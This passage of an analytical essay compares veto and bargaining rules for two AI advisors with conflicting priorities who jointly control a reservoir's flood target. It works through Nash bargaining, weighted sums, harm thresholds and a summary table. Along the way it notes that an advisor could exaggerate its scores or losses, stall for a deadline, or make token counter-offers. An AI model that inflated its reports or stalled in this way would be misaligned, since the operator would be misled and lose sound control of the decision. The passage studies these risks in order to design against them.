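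If the operator, acting as judge, judged 80% of proposals correctly, 80 of the 100 good ones would pass, including 48 of the 60 contested ones. But the studies that measured judges' accuracy all used questions with right answers, and the operator must also decide how much flood risk to accept for a given amount of water. The operator may be the right person to make that trade-off. Neither advisor could block the decision, though, so a flood agency that agreed to joint control only because it had a veto would lose that veto.

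### Bargaining and weighing

A formula could also choose the proposal. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over the default. In the earlier package, the embankment was worth 16 points to the flood advisor and cost the supply advisor 4, and each percentage point added to the target moved one point from the flood advisor to the supply advisor. If the target rises by t points from 60%, the product is

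(16 − t) × (t − 4)

which is highest at t = 10. The Nash solution is therefore the embankment with a 70% target, which gives each advisor 6 points and a product of 36. With a 65% target, the gains would be 11 and 1, and the product only 11.

Multiplying all of one advisor's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide how many flood points equal one supply point.

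A weighted sum requires that decision. With equal weights, the two gains add up to 12 points at every target between the advisors' ideals, so the best choice includes the embankment, but any target from 40% to 80% does equally well. If the flood advisor's weight is 0.6 and the supply advisor's is 0.4, each percentage point added to the target lowers the sum by 0.2. The best choice is then the embankment with a 40% target, which lowers the supply advisor's score by 24 points. With the weights reversed, the best target is 80%. If each further point away from an advisor's ideal lowered its score by more than the last, the best target would usually lie between the two. Doubling one model's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a model that learns to exaggerate can move the choice towards its own ideal.

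A weighted sum and Nash's solution differ most on the contested proposals. If the weights matched the operator's own balance and the scores were accurate, a weighted sum would pass all 100 good proposals, because that balance determines which proposals are good, but it would protect neither priority. Nash's solution never leaves an advisor worse off than the default, so it blocks the contested proposals, as unanimity does, unless a package can compensate the advisor who loses. Nash's solution helps when a deal exists but nobody offers it, as often happened in Ali's games.

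The Nash result also depends heavily on the default. Suppose the target reverts to 45% if the advisors don't agree. Compared with 60%, this default is 15 points better for the flood advisor and 15 worse for the supply advisor, so the product becomes

(1 − t) × (t + 11)

It is highest at t = −5, the embankment with a 55% target. Each advisor still gains 6 points over the default, but the agreed level is 15 points lower than before. The weighted sum's choice would not change, because the default doesn't affect which proposal has the highest total.

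An operator could combine the two ideas by excluding any proposal that leaves either advisor worse off by more than a fixed amount, then choosing the one with the highest weighted sum from the rest. Each advisor would keep a veto, but only over large losses.

### Limits on the veto

Courts and parliaments already restrict vetoes in several ways, and their experience shows that such limits are workable. It doesn't show how two AI advisors would respond, so for AI systems these limits are best treated as proposals.

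Under a **harm threshold**, an advisor may block only proposals that would make it lose more than a set amount, say 5 points. The embankment would then pass by itself, because the supply advisor loses only 4. Raising the target from 60% to 65% would also pass. But the operator could repeat that increase until the target reached 80%, and the flood advisor would have lost 20 points without being able to block any step. Measuring every loss from the original 60% prevents this. The threshold should also use something others can check, such as the forecast chance of flooding the town, since an advisor could otherwise exaggerate its losses to keep its veto.

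**A limited number of vetoes.** In American federal trials for serious crimes that don't carry the death penalty, the prosecution can normally reject six potential jurors without giving a reason, and the defence ten. An advisor with a similar limit would have to save its vetoes for the worst proposals. Suppose ten proposals in a year would take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points from the flood advisor. With three vetoes, it could block the last three and avoid losing 27 of the 55 points, but only if it knew which proposals were coming. A proposer could also use up the vetoes with decoys and then submit a dangerous change, so this limit is a poor choice for flood safety.

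A veto can have **an expiry date**. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them permanently. A veto that expires delays both good and bad actions instead of blocking them. It is often better to put the expiry date on the change instead. In the earlier example of a one-month dry forecast, a forward-looking flood advisor would block a target of 68% only because the change could outlast the forecast. If the target returned to 60% automatically, both advisors would gain and could approve the change, as Dziuda and Loeper's model predicts.

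**A reversible trial.** The operator could try a higher target for two weeks and then restore the old one. If the advisors disagree about how the river will respond, the results may settle the question. If they disagree about goals, the flood advisor will block the trial for the same reason it blocks the permanent change. The operator could allow trials with only one approval, but then the other advisor would have no protection against harm during the trial. Manski's argument for testing different policies side by side supports using trials to learn, but not running them without both advisors' approval.

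**A duty to make a counter-proposal** would require an advisor that blocks a change to name one it would approve. Germany's parliament has a similar duty, since it can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, as it did in 1982 when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. If the target were 90% and the operator proposed 62%, the supply advisor would block that and could offer 80%, which the flood advisor would accept. If the target were 60%, the flood advisor would offer 50%, the supply advisor would offer 70%, and nothing would pass. Ali's games provide some indirect evidence for this duty, because more deals passed once the proposer could see how many groups each plan would help. The duty leaves both vetoes intact and takes a model only seconds to meet, though an advisor can satisfy it with an offer that the other will predictably reject.

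**Referral to a person.** If the advisors haven't agreed after, say, 48 hours, the operator could decide. The debate experiments suggest that people judge facts better after hearing both sides, but not that they make better choices between goals. A deadline also changes how the advisors bargain. If both expect the operator to choose 65%, that is the real default, whatever the gates do in the meantime, so the supply advisor can get an increase from 60% by waiting.

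### How the rules compare

Each entry below compares a rule with unanimity between advisors that judge fairly accurately:

| Rule | Good actions lost | Bad actions passed | Protection of each priority | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | Fewer, if at least three voters mostly share a goal | Still few | Full | Poor labels can cause needless vetoes |
| Advocates and a judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | None | The more persuasive side can win |
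| Nash bargaining | Fewer, where a shared gain exists | Still few | Full | Whoever sets the default shapes the deal |
| Weighted sum | Fewest, if weights and scores are right | Few, on the same condition | None | Exaggerated scores win |
| Harm threshold | Fewer | More, but mostly minor | Against large losses only | Small losses add up |
| Veto budget | Fewer | More once the vetoes run out | For a few proposals | Decoys can exhaust the budget |
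| Veto that lapses | Delayed instead of lost | Delayed instead of stopped | Temporary | The proposer can wait |
| Change that expires | Fewer temporary measures | Few, and short-lived | Full | Good changes also lapse |
| Trial with one approval | Fewer | More, but short-lived | Against lasting changes only | Some harm can't be undone |
| Counter-proposal duty | Fewer, where a shared gain exists | Still few | Full | Token offers |
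| Referral to a person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Until the deadline | The favoured advisor can stall |
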